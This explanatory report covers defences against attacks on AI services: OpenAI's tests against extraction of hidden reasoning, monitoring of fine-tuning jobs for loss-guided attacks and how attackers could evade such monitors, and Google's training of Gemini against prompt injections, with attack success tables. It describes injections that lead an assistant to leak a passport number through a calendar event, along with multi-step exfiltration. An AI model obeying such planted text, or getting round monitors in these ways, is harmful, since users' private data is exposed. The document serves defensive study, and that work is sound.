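OpenAI has tested safeguards for a different hidden signal, the reasoning steps that its models work through but customers can't see. Someone who recovers those steps can train another model on them without permission, which OpenAI calls adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the safeguards. On average, the attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

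Because the attackers adapted, the result is more convincing than one from a test with fixed prompts. But the test is OpenAI's own and concerns distillation, not prompt injection. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't show which change mattered. OpenAI trained the new model to refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and restricted the reuse of hidden reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, says the service now links the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if the customer edits an earlier message.

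Testing the old model with the new safeguards would help separate these effects. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so such a test may be possible. A provider that restricts access to its training loss in several ways should likewise test each measure separately and then all together. Otherwise it may keep a measure that inconveniences developers without adding protection.

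Testers need access to the whole service, as the history of this signal also shows. In July 2026, outside researchers found that they could recover a strong model's encrypted reasoning with the help of a weaker model from the same company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says that the method worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies acknowledged the report. Testing only the strong model would have missed this. Similarly, a provider could restrict training losses on one tuning service while another still reports detailed losses for the same model.

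Training losses may be harder to protect than hidden reasoning. OpenAI does not intend to show customers the reasoning, so a classifier can block any answer that contains it. But a fine-tuning service returns losses on purpose, and an attacker can learn a little from each one.

### Monitoring fine-tuning jobs

A provider that continues to report useful losses can look for customers who misuse them. Labunets and colleagues claimed that their jobs were indistinguishable from benign ones, but they didn't test this with a detector. The claim seems much less plausible if the observer is a provider that can see whole jobs rather than someone who reads a few training examples.

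The following is inferred from their method, not from tests of a detector. Each job trained on 1,000 examples and left the model almost unchanged, although customers normally tune a model to change it. The examples in a job all had the same answer, and their prompts differed by only a token or so, so a developer would learn very little from training on them. The next job in the search used almost the same prompts, and the attacker had no reason to use any of the tuned models.

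Any one of these signs may be innocent. A beginner may set the learning rate far too low, and a company may create test jobs automatically whenever it updates its software. An auditor checking whether a training loss leaks information would produce much the same pattern as an attacker. But probably few ordinary customers would run dozens of jobs in a row that each show all the signs.

If the provider enforces a minimum learning rate, monitoring loses one of the clearest signs of an attack, because the attacker's jobs will change the model as ordinary jobs do. The provider can still check for similarity between the examples in a job. An attacker could mix in unrelated examples to evade this check, but that would leave room for fewer candidates in each job and at least slow the search.

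He could also divide the jobs among several accounts. The provider would then have to compare training files from different customers. This raises privacy questions, though the provider could compare automatically generated fingerprints instead of having staff read the files. OpenAI has linked accounts when investigating distillation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. The company traced the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users by looking for related patterns in prompts.

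That campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI fully disrupted it by 28 July. A monitor for loss-guided attacks would have to work much faster, because a search on Gemini 1.0 Pro took about 15 hours and the provider can't withdraw the finished text. The provider could instead check a series of jobs before releasing their losses.

False alarms limit what the provider can do automatically. Suppose it has 10,000 tuning customers, five of whom are attackers, and its monitor detects four of the attackers but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest customers. It would flag 54 customers, 50 of them honest. Suspending all 54 would be hard to justify, but the provider could give them less detailed losses while someone reviews their jobs. To test the monitor, the provider could mix simulated attacks into records of ordinary jobs and let the testers running those attacks change them to avoid detection.

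### Training Gemini on prompt injections

Restrictions and monitoring don't help against an attack text that someone has already computed. Google tried to make Gemini 2.5 ignore such texts by training it on successful attacks. Shi and colleagues generated conversations that contained simulated private data, such as passport numbers, and used three automated attacks to find injections that made the model send the data to an attacker. A language model then turned these injections into thousands of new ones in different styles.

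To get examples of the right response, the researchers added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept the answers in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They filtered these answers with a second model and trained Gemini on those that remained. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

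To see whether the training helped with unfamiliar tools, the researchers included an email tool in the training examples and left out a calendar tool. In the calendar attack, the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation, and the planted text makes the assistant copy a passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. The researchers computed new attacks for each model and tested them on held-out conversations.

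| Tool | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP, guided by answers alone | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Persuasive text, guided by probability | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random tokens, guided by probability | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP, guided by answers alone | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Persuasive text, guided by probability | 96.8% | 59.6% |
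| Calendar | Random tokens, guided by probability | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell by about 47%. In their table, the drop is 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. It was largest for random tokens, the attack most like the one through the fine-tuning interface. It was smallest for TAP with the calendar tool, which still succeeded almost every time and needed only 2,160 queries to find its best text.

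These results are for the Flash versions of Gemini. The random-token attack still worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the training may not have removed this weakness from the whole family. The two generations of Gemini being compared also differ in more than this training. The researchers think the newer model's greater ability may have made it easier to attack with ordinary language, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests.

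The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran adaptive tests, computing new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that without these tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. But the adaptive tests used the same three kinds of attack that had supplied the training examples, so a new kind might succeed more often.

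The training doesn't seem to have made Gemini 2.5 Flash noticeably worse at other tasks. At launch, it scored 1392 on the public leaderboard LMArena, about the same as other leading models. A comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the training would be stronger evidence, because a small loss of quality could easily go unnoticed on a leaderboard.

Combining the training with the warning worked much better than training alone. With the calendar tool, TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, compared with 94.6% without it. The warning probably provided most of this protection, since it had already reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. But the warning tells the model not to share private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to share it, for instance by sending a passport number to a travel agent. The warning is also only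 an instruction in the prompt, like spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which stronger attacks defeated.

### Limiting what an assistant may do

Software that controls an assistant's tools can block an action even when the model has followed a planted instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and planted text raises the probability that the assistant will try to forward the mailbox from 5% to 95%. If the software blocks all outgoing messages once the assistant has read untrusted text, the attacker gains nothing from the higher probability. This protection works even if the attacker can see the loss or has the model's weights.

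Shi and colleagues recommend combining such limits with training. One example they mention is CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

The limits have to cover every way information can leave. A rule against sending email would not have stopped the calendar attack, because the assistant only edited an event the attacker could also see. Editing a shared document or requesting a web page could reveal information in the same way. A provider or developer should therefore list which tools can change something outsiders can read, and restrict all of them after the assistant has read untrusted text.

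A complete ban would make many assistants much less useful. People want them to answer emails and accept invitations, which means acting on text that other people wrote. The software could allow replies to the original sender but require the user's approval for new recipients or attachments. This helps only if the approval request shows exactly what the assistant will send and to whom. If requests appear too often, users may approve them without reading them.

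Another option is to have a second model check whether an action fits the user's request. Shi and colleagues tested a version that sees the request and the assistant's proposed response but not the untrusted text, so the attacker can't address it directly. This and the other classifiers they tried gave only moderate protection against attacks computed for an undefended model. Such a check can still make mistakes when the request is vague. "Deal with my latest email" could justify almost any action, while "summarise my latest email" gives no reason to send anything.

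The tests for Gemini covered attacks that needed only one additional function call. An attacker might divide the task into several steps, such as saving private data in a document and sharing that document later. Software that judges each action separately could allow both steps. To prevent this, it would have to track which data is private and which actions the model took after reading untrusted text, even after the conversation ends.
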